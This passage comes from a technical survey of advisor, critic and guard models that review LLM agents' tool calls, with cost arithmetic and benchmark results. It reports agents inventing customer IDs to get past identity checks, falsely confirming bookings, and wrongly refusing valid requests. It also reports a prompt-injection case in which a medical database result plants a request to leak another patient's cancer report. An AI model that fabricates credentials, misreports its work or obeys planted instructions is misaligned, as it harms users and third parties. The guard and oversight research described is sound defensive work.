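| Agent runs for training | About 250,000 or more | 32,000 in a typical example | 12,800 on BFCL-v3 |

Caddie's figure comes from 2,000 training steps with a batch size of 128. That many runs is feasible with a 4B agent on the developer's own processors. But Asawa and colleagues estimate that even 32,000 calls to a leading model would cost thousands of dollars, so they trained the advisor with cheaper models and then moved it to stronger ones. AdviSD needs fewer runs, but both the runs and Gemini's reviews are billed at commercial prices.

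Caddie also has to restore the same situation 16 times. Replaying the earlier steps is often enough when the agent is searching a fixed collection. A coding task may require saved copies of both the files and the running programs, and actions that affect outside services may be impossible to repeat safely.

This kind of training can be impractical when agent runs are slow and expensive. *Hindsight Structured Advice Distillation* (2026) trains an advisor for a financial research agent whose runs each take about four minutes and cost about a dollar. One pass over its 1,819 training questions, with eight pieces of advice for each, would take 14,552 runs, or about $14,500 and 970 hours of agent time. The paper's reinforcement learning therefore rewards the advisor for matching a teacher model's advice, without running the agent.

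## Anthropic's advisor tool: a stronger model on request

Training an advisor on results takes thousands of agent runs. A developer can avoid this by paying for a stronger model's advice during the task. Anthropic released a tool for this in beta on 9 April 2026 and described it in *The advisor strategy* (2026). A cheaper model, which Anthropic calls the executor, carries out the whole task and can call a stronger model when it needs guidance. This reverses a common arrangement in which a large model splits up a job and hands the parts to smaller ones.

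The tool is still in beta, but more models can now serve as advisors. In June, Anthropic's *Advisor tool* page allowed only Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. The current version also allows Sonnet models and the more capable Fable and Mythos models, as long as the advisor is at least as capable as the agent. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has its own version, which Anthropic's *Escalate hard decisions with the advisor tool* labels experimental. OpenRouter, which gives access to many companies' models, launched a similar tool in June that works across companies, as podcast host Jon Krohn reports in *The Open-Weight 2.8-Trillion Parameter Competing at the Frontier*.

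### One call, step by step

*Advisor* (Avilla, 2026) presents a complete session from Managed Agents, Anthropic's service for hosting agents. The agent, Sonnet 5, had to design the part of a payment system that handles refunds, with Opus 5 as its advisor. Phone apps on poor connections would sometimes send the same request twice, so the system risked paying a refund twice. The agent's standing prompt told it to consult the advisor before any decision that would be hard to reverse.

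A call works like this:

1. The agent calls the advisor with no arguments. As with Caddie, it chooses the moment but can't ask a question.
2. Anthropic's servers send the advisor the whole transcript, including the standing prompt, the tool descriptions, all earlier results and whatever the agent has written so far in its current turn.
3. The advisor reasons and writes a plan or a correction. It has no tools, so it can't open a file or check a fact.
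4. The servers discard the reasoning and add the advice, typically 400 to 700 tokens, to the agent's prompt. The agent then carries on. If the advisor is overloaded or takes too long, the agent receives an error message and continues without advice.

In Avilla's session, the agent consulted the advisor once, then listed what it had changed. The server would now save each refund request under a unique key before paying, so it could recognise repeats. A second check would keep total refunds from exceeding the original payment. The consultation accounted for $0.07 of the session's $0.21 cost.

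### The launch results

On SWE-bench Multilingual, Sonnet 4.6 gained 2.7 percentage points with Opus 4.6 as its advisor, and the cost per task fell by 11.9%. *Can Opus + Sonnet Advisor Cut Costs While Raising AI Benchmark Scores?*, from besthub.dev, reports that the score rose from 72.1% to 74.8% and the cost fell from $1.09 to $0.96. The scores are averages of five runs over 300 tasks, so the gain is about eight tasks per run.

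According to Anthropic's footnotes, the two sets of runs differed in more than the advisor. Sonnet alone used adaptive thinking, in which the model decides how much to reason before it responds. Sonnet with the advisor had thinking turned off and used a prompt that Anthropic recommends for coding. Developers pay for thinking tokens, so turning thinking off would probably have saved money even without an advisor. Less thinking would normally lower the score, in which case the advisor contributed more than 2.7 points, but the coding prompt may have raised the score on its own. A run of Sonnet with thinking off and no advisor would have separated these effects.

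Sonnet also scored higher and cost less with the advisor on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 command-line tasks, and on BrowseComp, a set of 1,266 questions about facts that are hard to find on the web. Thinking was off in all runs on both benchmarks, so it can't explain those savings.

Haiku 4.5, Anthropic's small model, gained the most, rising from 19.7% to 41.2% on BrowseComp. This comparison is cleaner because thinking was off in both conditions and Haiku didn't use the coding prompt. The benchmark also has too many questions for chance to explain a gain of 21.5 points. Haiku with the advisor still scored 29% lower than Sonnet alone in relative terms, which puts Sonnet at about 58%, or 17 points ahead.

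The combination cost 85% less per question than Sonnet alone, and roughly a fifth as much per correct answer. Haiku's lower price explains only part of the saving. eesel AI's *Anthropic API pricing in 2026* lists Haiku 4.5 at a third of Sonnet 4.6's price per token, so Haiku must also have used less than half as many tokens. It may have stopped searching sooner, which could be one reason it still scored lower than Sonnet.

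### A wider gap between the models

According to Anthropic, the advisor helps less as the agent's ability approaches the advisor's. The launch results fit this, since Haiku gained far more than Sonnet, although the two figures come from different benchmarks. The earlier cases in which a model's advice hurt another copy of itself also fit, with Kimi K3 on MuSiQue and Gemini on telecom tasks.

A newer test paired Sonnet 5 as the agent with a much stronger advisor, Fable 5. Anthropic's *Claude models explained* reports that the pair came within 10% of Fable 5's score on SWE-bench Pro at 63% of the price. Krohn reports that the test used 482 tasks. The figures below are approximate values from Anthropic's chart, as given in circleghost's Chinese-language newsletter post *一個 Agent 不該做完所有事*.

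| Set-up | Solved | Cost per task | Cost per solved task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 5 alone | 75.5% | $0.75 | $0.99 |
| Sonnet 5 with Fable 5 as advisor | 84% | $1.43 | $1.70 |
| Fable 5 alone | 91% | $2.24 | $2.46 |

Here the advisor nearly doubled the cost. Each additional solved task cost about $8, which is a good price if the alternative is an hour of an engineer's time.

A simpler way to combine the two models would be to give some tasks to Fable 5 and the rest to Sonnet 5, at random. Sending 46% of the tasks to Fable 5 would also cost $1.43 per task on average, and it would solve about 82.6% of them. The advisor's lead over this coin toss is only 1.4 points, or about seven tasks. That is too small to mean much when the figures come from a chart. (Fable 5's 91% is also well above the 80.0% in Anthropic's system card, so these 482 tasks may be an easier selection, or the set-up may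 have been more favourable.)

A third option is to use the stronger model for everything but lower its effort setting, which controls how much Anthropic's models deliberate and check. Martin (2026) reports in *Reducing cost and improving performance with Claude Platform* that Fable 5.1 at low effort matched Fable 5 at high effort on CursorBench 3.2, a coding benchmark, for a third of the cost. In *Claude models explained*, Anthropic recommends starting with the most capable model by default and adjusting its effort. The published comparison on SWE-bench Pro doesn't include Fable 5 at low effort, which would be the most useful baseline for the advisor.

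Independent tests of the tool are scarce. Schmalbach tried it in Claude Code on a single task, finding the parts of a codebase relevant to one kind of behaviour without changing anything. One task is too few to show whether an advisor helps. *Ask Your Advisor* tested a similar arrangement more thoroughly with Gemini models and found that the benefit depended heavily on when the advice arrived.

### What a call costs

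The advisor usually produces 1,400 to 1,800 tokens per call, including its reasoning. It also has to read the transcript, and in a long task the reading costs more than the writing. If the transcript has $L$ tokens and the advisor writes $W$ tokens, the call costs

$$C = \frac{L\,p_{\text{in}} + W\,p_{\text{out}}}{1{,}000{,}000},$$

where $p_{\text{in}}$ and $p_{\text{out}}$ are the advisor's prices per million tokens.

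Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* gives that model's prices as $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. For Opus 5.5, Anthropic charges $0.20 per million tokens read from the cache, which is 5% of the input price, so the input price is $4. The example assumes an output price of $20, because output costs five times as much as input for the other Claude models.

The agent in the earlier cost example starts with a prompt of 10,000 tokens, which grows by 1,000 with each step. If the agent is Sonnet 5 and would need 40 steps without advice, the whole run costs about $0.47. eesel AI lists Sonnet 5's prices per million tokens as $2 for input, $10 for output and $0.20 for cached input, and adding new text to the cache costs 1.25 times the input price. At step 40, the agent reads 48,000 tokens from the cache ($0.0096), adds 1,000 new ones ($0.0025) and writes perhaps 300 ($0.0030),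 for a total of about $0.015.

The table shows how much one call adds if the advisor writes 1,600 tokens, and how many steps the advice would have to cut from the end of the run to offset that.

| Advisor | When called | Reading | Writing | Total | Steps to save |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5 | After step 3 | $0.052 | $0.032 | $0.084 | About 6 |
| Opus 5.5 | After step 20 | $0.120 | $0.032 | $0.152 | About 11 |
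| Fable 5.2 | After step 3 | $0.104 | $0.064 | $0.168 | About 12 |
| Fable 5.2 | After step 20 | $0.240 | $0.064 | $0.304 | More than the 20 left |

An early call costs much less than a later one and can save more steps. A call to Fable 5.2 halfway through costs more than all the agent's remaining steps would, so it is only worth making if it raises the chance of success.

The advisor looks expensive here because the agent's own steps get a cache discount. Without that discount, the last step would cost 10 cents instead of 1.5, and saving two steps would pay for the Opus call after step 20. An agent that writes more per step also recovers the cost of the call sooner.

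The SWE-bench Pro result roughly matches this arithmetic. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's fix for Fable 5's high cost*, the agent called Fable 5 about once per task, and the pair cost $0.68 more per task than Sonnet alone. At Fable 5's prices of $10 and $50, the extra $0.68 would pay for one call with a transcript of about 60,000 tokens, if the agent's own costs stayed the same.

Developers can also turn on caching for the advisor, so that each call rereads the earlier part of the transcript at the discounted price. Anthropic says this saves money from about three calls per conversation. In the example with Opus 5.5, if the calls come after steps 3 and 40, reading costs $0.25 with or without the cache, because most of the transcript is new at the second call. With a third call after step 20, the cache cuts the reading cost from $0.37 to $0.26.

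This assumes that each call comes within five minutes of the last, because the standard cache expires after that. If every call came too late, the developer would pay the surcharge without any benefit, and the input for the three calls would cost about $0.47. A one-hour cache is available, but adding text to it costs twice the input price, which brings the total to $0.41.

Hard problems can also raise the cost of the advisor's output. On one difficult reasoning benchmark, the advisor averaged 4,200 to 5,900 tokens per call. Capping each call at 2,048 tokens cut the average to between 630 and 840, because the advisor is given its budget and plans for it. Anthropic detected no loss of accuracy, but with only 40 problems per configuration, it could have missed a loss of several points.

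### When the agent asks

By default, agents tend to call the advisor too rarely on coding tasks, so Anthropic suggests a prompt that specifies when to call it. The agent should first explore the task, for instance by finding the relevant files, and then consult the advisor before writing anything or settling on an interpretation. It should consult again when it is stuck, when it is considering a change of approach, and when the task seems complete. Before that last call, it should save its work in case the session ends while the advisor is running. With this prompt, agents make around two or three calls per task.

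Anthropic also tested a short reminder for agents that hadn't consulted the advisor in their first turn. Before the second turn, the system added a message that pointed this out and suggested a call if the task had a difficult design decision. The reminder raised the pass rate of Haiku 4.5 by roughly 7 points. It had no measurable effect on Sonnet and slightly lowered the pass rate of Opus, which usually calls the advisor at a suitable rate without it.

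When reminded, Haiku consulted the advisor immediately in 98% of attempts, and Sonnet in 74%. Calling this early is a problem if the agent hasn't yet read enough for the advisor to work with. On tasks where the agent's first call would normally have come at turn 7 or later, a reminder at turn 2 was associated with a drop of 3 to 4 points. Anthropic's explanation is that the early call can replace a better-timed later one. The finding is a correlation, so those tasks may also have differed in other ways, but the explanation is plausible because at turn 2 the advisor has little to read besides the task and no tools to find out more.

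Stricter instructions had similarly mixed effects. One prompt required Haiku to consult the advisor before its first change to any file, even a one-line edit. A close variant raised Haiku's pass rate by about 7.5 points on a coding benchmark but lowered its score by about 4 points on 1,266 web-browsing questions. A similar rule raised Opus's scores by 7 to 10 points on tasks where it had been calling the advisor too rarely, but led to needless calls on other tasks, and the overall effect was roughly zero. A rule that suits one kind of work may not suit another, which is a reason to learn from data when to call the advisor.

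The suggested prompt also instructs the agent to give the advice serious weight, but to adapt if a recommended step fails or a file contradicts a specific claim. If the agent's evidence conflicts with the advice, it should call the advisor again and describe the conflict. This extra call reduces the risk that the agent follows confident but mistaken advice, though it can't help much when the agent has no evidence that the advice is wrong.

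### Advice the developer cannot read

The developer receives the advice as ordinary text when the advisor is Opus 4.8, but as an encrypted block when it is Opus 5.5. Anthropic's servers decrypt the block and put the text into the agent's prompt, so the agent reads the full advice, which the developer never sees. Anthropic sets the form by policy for each advisor model, and Avilla notes that the policy can change without any change to the interface.

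The developer therefore can't check the advisor's words afterwards. The developer can still see when the agent consulted the advisor, how many tokens the call used and what the agent did next. But if the agent deletes the wrong file, the developer can't tell whether the advisor recommended it or the agent misread or ignored good advice. The transcript sent to the advisor also includes any hostile text from web pages the agent has read. If that text influenced the advice, nobody outside Anthropic could find where that happened.

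In Avilla's session, the advice was hidden, so only the agent's own account of it remains. The agent explained at length what it had changed because of the advice, and described the handling of repeated requests as the biggest change from its initial draft. The published record contains no such draft, so a reader can't check which ideas came from Opus 5 and which Sonnet 5 would have had anyway.

A developer who needs a record of the advice can choose Opus 4.8, though it is an older model. The developer can also build the loop by hand, sending the transcript to the stronger model in an ordinary request and passing its reply to the agent, much as *Steer, Don't Solve* did with Opus 4.6. This takes more work, but it lets the developer log the advice and, if necessary, stop it before it reaches the agent.

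## Reviewing tool calls before they run in customer service

In customer service, an advisor that waits for the agent to ask may help too late, because one wrong tool call can determine the outcome. Saeidi and colleagues describe a τ-bench customer who wants to exchange a camera with 3× zoom for the available model with the most zoom and pay the difference by PayPal. Qwen3-8B found the right camera, but it called the exchange tool without asking the customer to confirm and charged the $170.68 difference to a credit card. When the customer asked for PayPal, the agent tried to change the payment method, but the shop's software allows that only for pending orders. A critic could have prevented this only by reviewing the exchange before it ran.

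### How CAST attaches reasons to single actions

Saeidi and colleagues' method, CAST (August 2026), trains a small critic for this job. τ-bench shows only whether a whole attempt succeeded, not which action was wrong, so CAST has to produce that information itself:

1. Qwen3-32B attempts each of 500 retail training tasks five times, which gives 2,500 trajectories.
2. A group of calls to a larger model examines every action. Two calls pick out the relevant rules and suitable tools. Three more each check for one kind of error: invented information, a broken rule or the wrong tool. A final call combines their findings into a written reason and a verdict.
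3. Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B learn to write these reasons and verdicts, which turns them into critics.
4. Qwen3-32B repeats the training tasks with a critic in the loop. The successful conversations become training data for a small agent, which learns to work with criticism.

The verdict on the action at step $t$ is

$$y_t = \mathbf{1}\big[\neg f_{\text{hall}} \land \neg f_{\text{domain}} \land \neg f_{\text{tool}}\big],$$

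where each $f$ is true if the check for that error finds one. A single finding is therefore enough to mark an action as wrong. The check for invented information is especially strict. Its prompt demands a flag for any value that doesn't appear word for word in the conversation, the rules or the tool descriptions.

The critic then trains on the loss

$$L = \lambda_{\text{exp}} L_{\text{exp}} + \lambda_{\text{ver}} L_{\text{ver}}.$$

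The first term measures how badly the critic predicts the reason, and the second measures how badly it predicts the verdict. The two constants set the relative weight of these terms.

Saeidi and colleagues describe CAST as converting outcomes into feedback on single actions. But the outcome has little effect on step 2, where the reasons come from the written rules and the task's list of correct actions. The outcome matters in step 4, which discards every failed conversation.

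### What the agent receives

In use, the critic writes out its reasoning about the proposed action and ends with a yes or no. If the answer is no, the agent revises the action.

In the camera example, CAST's own 8B agent also tried to make the exchange too early. The critic rejected the call because the policy requires the agent to explain an exchange and get an explicit yes first. The agent then told the customer that 10× was the highest zoom available and gave the extra cost. The customer agreed and asked to pay by PayPal, and the critic approved the new call.

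Saeidi and colleagues also varied how many rounds of revision the system allowed. More rounds used more tokens, but pass^4 peaked at three rounds for Qwen3-32B and at four for their retrained 4B agent.

### Results over repeated trials

The telecom and telehealth tasks come from τ-Trait, an extension of τ-bench with more varied customers. The table shows Qwen3-32B's results, in percent, with and without the 4B critic.

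| Domain | Tasks | pass^1 alone | pass^1 with critic | pass^4 alone | pass^4 with critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retail | 115 | 33.0 | 35.0 | 8.2 | 10.0 |
| Airline | 50 | 29.6 | 26.5 | 15.2 | 12.0 |
| Telecom | 18 | 36.1 | 33.3 | 16.7 | 16.7 |
| Telehealth | 20 | 28.0 | 32.5 | 6.0 | 25.0 |
| Average | | 31.7 | 31.8 | 11.5 | 15.9 |

The average pass^4 rises by 4.4 points, but only because of telehealth, where a 19-point gain amounts to about four tasks. The average across the other domains falls. The baseline, which has Qwen3-32B write its reasoning and tool calls as text, is also weak. Qwen3-32B averaged about 32% on pass^1 and 19% on pass^4 with its built-in tool-call format and no critic.

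The 8B critic seems to do better, with an average pass^4 of 19.5%. However, its 16 scores with Qwen3-32B are identical to the 16 that Saeidi and colleagues report for their retrained 8B agent with the same critic. Two such different agents are unlikely to match on every score, so at least one set is probably a copying error. Until someone corrects it, the 8B critic's gains with either agent are in doubt.

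The critic raised the retrained 4B agent's pass^1 from 26.1% to 28.3% in retail and from 19.0% to 27.5% in airline, but pass^4 fell from 16.5% to 9.6% in retail and from 12.0% to 10.0% in airline. With the critic interrupting it, the agent no longer consistently solved some retail tasks that it had learned to solve every time.

The evidence that training improves the critic is much stronger. When Saeidi and colleagues used GPT-4.1 as the critic without training it, Qwen3-32B's average pass^1 fell from 31.7% to 22.8%, and its pass^4 fell to 6.0%. GPT-4.1 rejected about two thirds of the valid actions (of all the actions it judged, 46.8% were valid but rejected and 24.0% were valid and accepted), compared with 18% for the trained 4B critic and 15% for the 8B one. Feedback from the trained critics led Qwen3-32B to correct 82–88% of its faulty actions.

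### A refund that breaks the airline's policy

Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Actor–Critic for Multi-turn LLM Agents*, used small open critics to supervise Claude Sonnet 4, a stronger commercial model whose parameters they could not change. In one of their airline tasks, a customer switches to a nonstop flight and removes a checked bag, which entitles him to a $61 refund. His account holds a travel certificate and a gift card.

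| Stage | Content |
|---|---|
| Proposed call | Update the reservation, with `certificate_9380982` as the payment method. |
| Critique | The policy does not allow a refund to a travel certificate. Use the original payment method. |
| Revised call | Make the same update, with `gift_card_5634230` as the payment method. |

The revised call succeeded, whereas Claude working alone used the certificate and failed the task. The critique identified the faulty part of the call and the rule it broke. Because only two payment methods were on file, ruling out the certificate left the agent one alternative.

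The system calls the critic only when the agent proposes to change the database, and the agent gets one chance to revise. The critic checks whether the agent is allowing something the policy forbids or refusing a valid request because of a rule that doesn't exist. Figures are success rates in percent, averaged over five runs.

| Critic for Claude Sonnet 4 | Retail | Airline |
|---|---|---|
| None | 69.6 | 50.4 |
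| Another copy of Claude Sonnet 4 | 72.7 | 49.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | 72.2 | 52.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 73.6 | 52.8 |
| Qwen3-32B | 76.5 | 54.0 |
| Trained Qwen3-8B | 76.5 | 54.4 |

With the trained critic, the agent completes about eight more retail tasks and two more airline tasks per run. With the untrained Qwen3-8B as critic, it completes only one more retail task and two more airline tasks than with Claude as critic. But the same ranking is supported by a second benchmark, UserBench, in which an agent has to work out a traveller's preferences and recommend one option. Claude scored 0.328 alone, 0.343 with itself as critic, 0.380 with Qwen3-8B and 0.418 with the trained version.

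To select training tasks for the critic, Jiang and colleagues had Claude attempt each practice task five times without the critic and kept the tasks it failed at least twice. They then ran those tasks with the untrained critic and kept the successful runs in which it had objected at least once. They trained the critic on its own judgments from these runs, including its approvals. This method doesn't need labels for individual actions, unlike CAST, which gets them from a larger model. However, a pointless objection becomes a training example if the agent succeeds anyway.

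### Apple's reviewer and its three-to-one ratio

In *Reinforced Agent*, an Apple paper for an ACL 2026 workshop, Ta, Zhu and Shayandeh (2026) set out to count how often a reviewer fixes a mistake and how often it causes one. The agent, GPT-4o, drafts a tool call, and a reviewer either approves it or sends back an objection, for up to five rounds.

On the single-turn tasks of BFCL, the best reviewer, OpenAI's o3-mini, corrected 36.8% of GPT-4o's errors and spoiled 11.7% of its correct responses. Ta and colleagues call this a benefit-to-risk ratio of about 3 to 1, but GPT-4o gave far more correct responses than wrong ones. When a suitable tool was available, GPT-4o alone handled 90.9% of the tasks correctly. At these rates, in 1,000 such tasks the reviewer would fix 33 of the 91 errors and spoil 106 of the 909 correct responses, so accuracy would fall to about 84%.

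Accuracy with this reviewer was 91.8%, so the two rates can't describe the whole test set in this way. Ta and colleagues define both rates as shares of all test cases, but that can't be right, since GPT-4o got far fewer than 36.8% of the cases wrong. The rates are useful for comparing reviewers, but they don't give the net effect.

Using a second copy of GPT-4o as the reviewer raised the average success rate on τ²-Bench from 48.7% to 55.8%. All of the gain came from telecom, where success rose from 41.2% to 64.0%. Success fell slightly in retail, from 62.9% to 62.6%, and in airline, from 42.0% to 40.7%.

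Policy violations fell from 31% to 18% of the agent's failures, while needless talk, which Ta and colleagues call over-verbalisation, rose from 10% to 27%. They attribute the increase to an overly sceptical reviewer that often treated a bare tool call as an incomplete answer. On BFCL, the reviewer flagged a call for having no results before it had run. An explicit instruction that a tool call can stand alone cut these redundant rounds from 23% of cases to 8%.

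A reviewer can also choose among several draft tool calls without affecting the customer's account, because none of them has run yet. Ta and colleagues had GPT-4o write five drafts and the reviewer pick the best. With this method, the agent scored at most 53.8% on τ²-Bench, slightly less than with written feedback.

Reviewing tool calls lengthened the average τ²-Bench conversation from 159 to 384 seconds, with about one review per turn over roughly 40 turns. It lengthened a single BFCL request from 1.3 to 7.9 seconds.

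### Eight kinds of error in scripted dialogues

*ToolCritic* (Hamad, Xu and colleagues, 2025) trains a critic to recognise eight specific errors. Most of its examples involve a customer who wants a bus from Vancouver to Seattle.

| Error | Example |
|---|---|
| Wrong tool | The agent searches for flights. |
| Call made too early | It searches before the customer has given a date. |
| Wrong required argument | It searches from the wrong city. |
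| Wrong optional argument | It excludes buses with transfers, although the customer didn't ask for that. |
| False confirmation | It tells the customer the ticket is booked but never calls the booking tool. |
| Hesitation | It asks about hotels when it has everything it needs to search. |
| Invented information | It lists three buses without searching. |
| Misread result | It reports that a successful booking failed. |

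The last four errors appear in the agent's message to the customer, so a critic that reads only tool calls would miss them.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet inserted one error into each of 2,400 correct dialogues. Hamad and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B as a critic on most of the altered dialogues and an equal number without errors. On held-out examples, the critic found about 90% of the inserted errors, and about 80% of its objections were right.

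They then tested it on real mistakes by other models. The customer's lines came from a script, and at every turn the agent received the correct history instead of its own earlier replies. This keeps the conversation coherent, but it also prevents a bad revision from affecting later turns, so the test leaves out one of the main risks of steering.

Claude 3 Sonnet made all the necessary calls, with no unwanted actions, in 14.2% of dialogues without the critic and 27.9% with it. The reported gain of up to 13 percentage points comes from this result. Claude's rate was 20.0% when the feedback named only the type of error, and 16.6% when Claude reviewed itself. Mistral Large 2 improved less, from 7.4% to 10.6%. Llama 3.1 70B went from 5.5% to 10.2%, but it apparently scored zero in one of its two runs both with and without the critic, so its gain is very weak evidence that the critic helped.

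Hamad and colleagues also examined the effect of the critic's feedback in 100 dialogues. They reported percentages, which are consistent with a total of 45 turns. With that total, 12 wrong responses became right, 12 acceptable ones improved, 13 didn't change in any useful way, and 3 correct ones became wrong. In the other 5 turns, the critic missed an error.

### What each design fixes, spoils and costs

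| System | Wrong responses fixed | Right responses spoiled | Extra model calls | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAST (Saeidi and colleagues) | 82–88% of faulty actions after feedback | Not reported; trained critics rejected 15–18% of valid actions | About 1.7 per action, if one revision is enough | Similar to other systems with helper models |
| Reinforced Agent (Ta and colleagues) | 36.8%, on BFCL only | 11.7%, on BFCL only | About one review per turn, plus revisions | 2.4 times as long on τ²-Bench |
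| Asymmetric Actor–Critic (Jiang and colleagues) | Not reported | Not reported | One review and up to one revision per database change | Not reported |
| ToolCritic (Hamad and colleagues) | 12 of 45 inspected turns | 3 of 45 | One review per turn, plus a revision in about 23% of turns | Not reported |

The rates in the table have different denominators, so they can't be used to rank the systems. CAST's estimate of 1.7 calls assumes that the critic rejects a third of all actions, as it did in Saeidi and colleagues' tests, and reviews each revision once.

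Reviewing only database changes requires the fewest critic calls, since most steps in these conversations are searches and messages. It also gives the critic fewer chances to raise a false objection. This may partly explain why an untrained Qwen3-8B helped Claude, while an untrained GPT-4.1, which judged every action, made Qwen3-32B perform much worse.

### Why a weaker reviewer can help a stronger agent

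The critic only had to compare one argument with one rule to catch the bad refund. Claude could find the flight, talk to the customer and work out the new fare, and could also repair the call once it knew what was wrong. A weak critic with a strong agent can work better than a strong critic with a weak agent, because the agent has the harder job.

Newer results weaken the argument that Claude gained so little from reviewing itself because an agent and reviewer that use the same model have the same blind spots. *PolicyGuard* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026) used the same model as agent and reviewer on the 50 airline tasks of τ²-Bench. The reviewer reads the whole conversation and checks each proposed database change against the policy and a checklist for that tool. If the reviewer blocks the call, it names the missing requirement or the next question to ask. GPT-5.4 wrote the checklists in advance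 for all the reviewers. The last two columns show how many tasks the agent solved in all four trials, without and with the reviewer.

| Agent and reviewer | pass^4 alone | pass^4 with reviewer | Tasks that call for a refusal (24) | Tasks that call for a change (26) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 46% | 58% | 18 → 24 | 5 → 5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72% | 78% | 23 → 24 | 13 → 15 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 48% | 60% | 18 → 24 | 6 → 6 |

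With the policy but no checklist, the gain was only 2 points for each model. The difference isn't statistically reliable, but it suggests that precise instructions for the reviewer may matter more than using a different model.

The three agents reliably solved 15 additional tasks, 13 of which called for a refusal. The reviewer was very good at stopping forbidden changes but did little to help agents carry out permitted ones.

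The reviewer also needs to see the conversation. When Kang and colleagues hid it from a GPT-5.4 reviewer, the agent failed all 104 attempts at tasks that called for a change. The reviewer could no longer tell whether the customer had agreed. Ordinary code checks that had access only to the call's arguments had a similar weakness, and lowered Claude Sonnet 4.6's pass^4 from 72% to 58%.

### Where review before the call does not help

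A critic can miss an obvious error. In one of Saeidi and colleagues' retail tasks, a customer wanted to change the grill in a pending order to match one that had already arrived. The agent swapped the two item numbers. The 8B critic repeated the mistake in its reasoning, described the arguments as accurate and approved the call. The shop's software then rejected the call because the item wasn't in that order. Ordinary code is better suited to this kind of check. *LedgerAgent* (2026) keeps a record of what the agent has observed and checks most proposed changes against the policy without extra model calls.

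Wrong refusals are harder to catch because there may be no call to review. In a retail task from Jiang and colleagues, a customer's order came to $1,166.98, but their card had only $1,131 left. Claude offered to cancel the order. The critic's feedback was to look for cheaper versions of the items first, which brought the total to $1,130.85. The paper's description of the system implies that the critic reviews only changes to the database. Such a critic would have let Claude's bad offer through because it was a message, so the critic must sometimes have reviewed more than the description implies.

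A correct objection helps only if the agent can act on it. Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The Verifier Tax*, using τ-bench and two small models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B. In each system, the same model planned, acted and reviewed. The reviewer intervened in up to 94% of conversations. After at least one rejection, GPT-OSS-20B completed at most 21% of its tasks and almost none of the complex retail ones. In most settings, fewer than 5% of conversations succeeded without breaching policy, while token use rose to between 2.0 and 2.8 times the baseline.

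Many of the breaches involved customer IDs that the agent had made up to get past the identity check. A reviewer can reject an invented ID, but the agent still has to ask the customer for the real details. Sah and colleagues allowed three attempts per turn and then ran the last proposal even if the reviewer still objected, so that the conversation could continue. Blocking that proposal would have prevented the breach, but the customer would still not have received a flight change or refund.

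## Safety guards that explain instead of stopping the task

A guard model is a critic that judges whether a proposed tool call is safe before it runs, whereas the customer-service reviewers looked for ordinary mistakes. In *ToolSafe*, Mou, Xue and colleagues (2026) built a guard for two risks. The first is that the user asks for something harmful, such as a faked video of two politicians to post as real. The second is prompt injection, in which the user's request is innocent but the agent follows instructions that somebody else planted in an email, web page or database record it reads.

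The agent should refuse a harmful request, but when it encounters planted instructions, it should ignore them and finish the user's task. A system that stops at the first sign of an attack therefore fails an innocent user.

### Three judgments and one reward

The guard, TS-Guard, has 7 billion parameters. It reads the user's request, the history, the tool descriptions and the proposed call. It writes a short analysis and then answers three questions:

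1. Is the user's request harmful?
2. Does the proposed call stem from an attack by a third party?
3. How harmful is the call itself: 0 (safe), 0.5 (doubtful) or 1 (clearly harmful)?

Write $\hat h$, $\hat v$ and $\hat y$ for the guard's three answers and $h^*$, $v^*$ and $y^*$ for the correct ones. The reward is

$$r = 1 - \tfrac{1}{3}\mathbf{1}[\hat h \neq h^*] - \tfrac{1}{3}\mathbf{1}[\hat v \neq v^*] - \tfrac{1}{3}\mathbf{1}[\hat y \neq y^*],$$

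so a guard that rates the call correctly but misses the attack behind it earns two thirds. Training compares each response with others to the same example, as in Caddie. Rewarding all three answers produced better detection and fewer false alarms than rewarding the rating alone.

### After an alarm

LlamaFirewall, an open-source guard system from 2025, ends the run when it detects an attack. Mou and colleagues' system, TS-Flow, blocks the tool call and gives the agent the guard's full output in place of the tool's result, with a suggestion to try safer tools. The agent then chooses another action.

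In one test, a user asked the agent to review the treatment plan of a chronically ill patient. A medical database returned a result containing a planted request to share another patient's cancer report. Without a guard, the agent shared the report and treated the job as done. With the guard, the agent received feedback that the user's request was harmless, but that the call to share the report probably came from an attack and had nothing to do with the treatment plan. The agent then dropped the call and used the prescription tool to review the plan.

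(The tool it nearly used was called `DiagnosisDataLeak`. About half of the attack tools in this benchmark have names or descriptions that give them away, which real ones presumably would not.)

### How well the guard detects unsafe calls

The table gives F1 scores, which combine the share of unsafe calls a guard catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. AgentHarm contains harmful and harmless user requests. Agent Security Bench (ASB) plants instructions in ten professional settings, and AgentDojo plants them in email, banking, travel and office chat.

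| Guard | AgentHarm | ASB | AgentDojo |
|---|---|---|---|
| TS-Guard | 90.2 | 94.8 | 86.2 |
| GPT-4o | 84.8 | 63.0 | 56.6 |
| ShieldAgent-THU | 82.6 | 54.4 | 58.9 |
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 86.3 | 13.6 | 3.2 |

Qwen3Guard, a text moderation model, recognises harmful requests but misses nearly all tool calls caused by planted instructions, probably because such a call can look ordinary on its own. On AgentDojo, GPT-4o caught all 352 unsafe calls, but its accuracy of 55.7% implies that it also flagged about 540 of the 868 safe ones. TS-Guard missed 37 unsafe calls and flagged 64 safe ones.

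TS-Guard was trained on three of ASB's ten settings, so the other two benchmarks are better tests of how it handles new situations. Its scores also depend on counting a "doubtful" rating as unsafe. If only the top rating counts, it flags 53% of the unsafe AgentDojo calls.

### Aborting compared with explaining

Mou and colleagues tested guarded agents built on GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-14B. The table averages their results for both agents over three kinds of attack: AgentDojo, ASB with instructions planted in tool results, and ASB with instructions planted in the user's message.

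| Set-up | Attack succeeded | User's task completed |
|---|---|---|
| No guard | 69.6% | 33.5% |
| TS-Guard in LlamaFirewall, which aborts | 4.2% | 26.8% |
| TS-Guard in TS-Flow, which explains | 5.0% | 40.3% |

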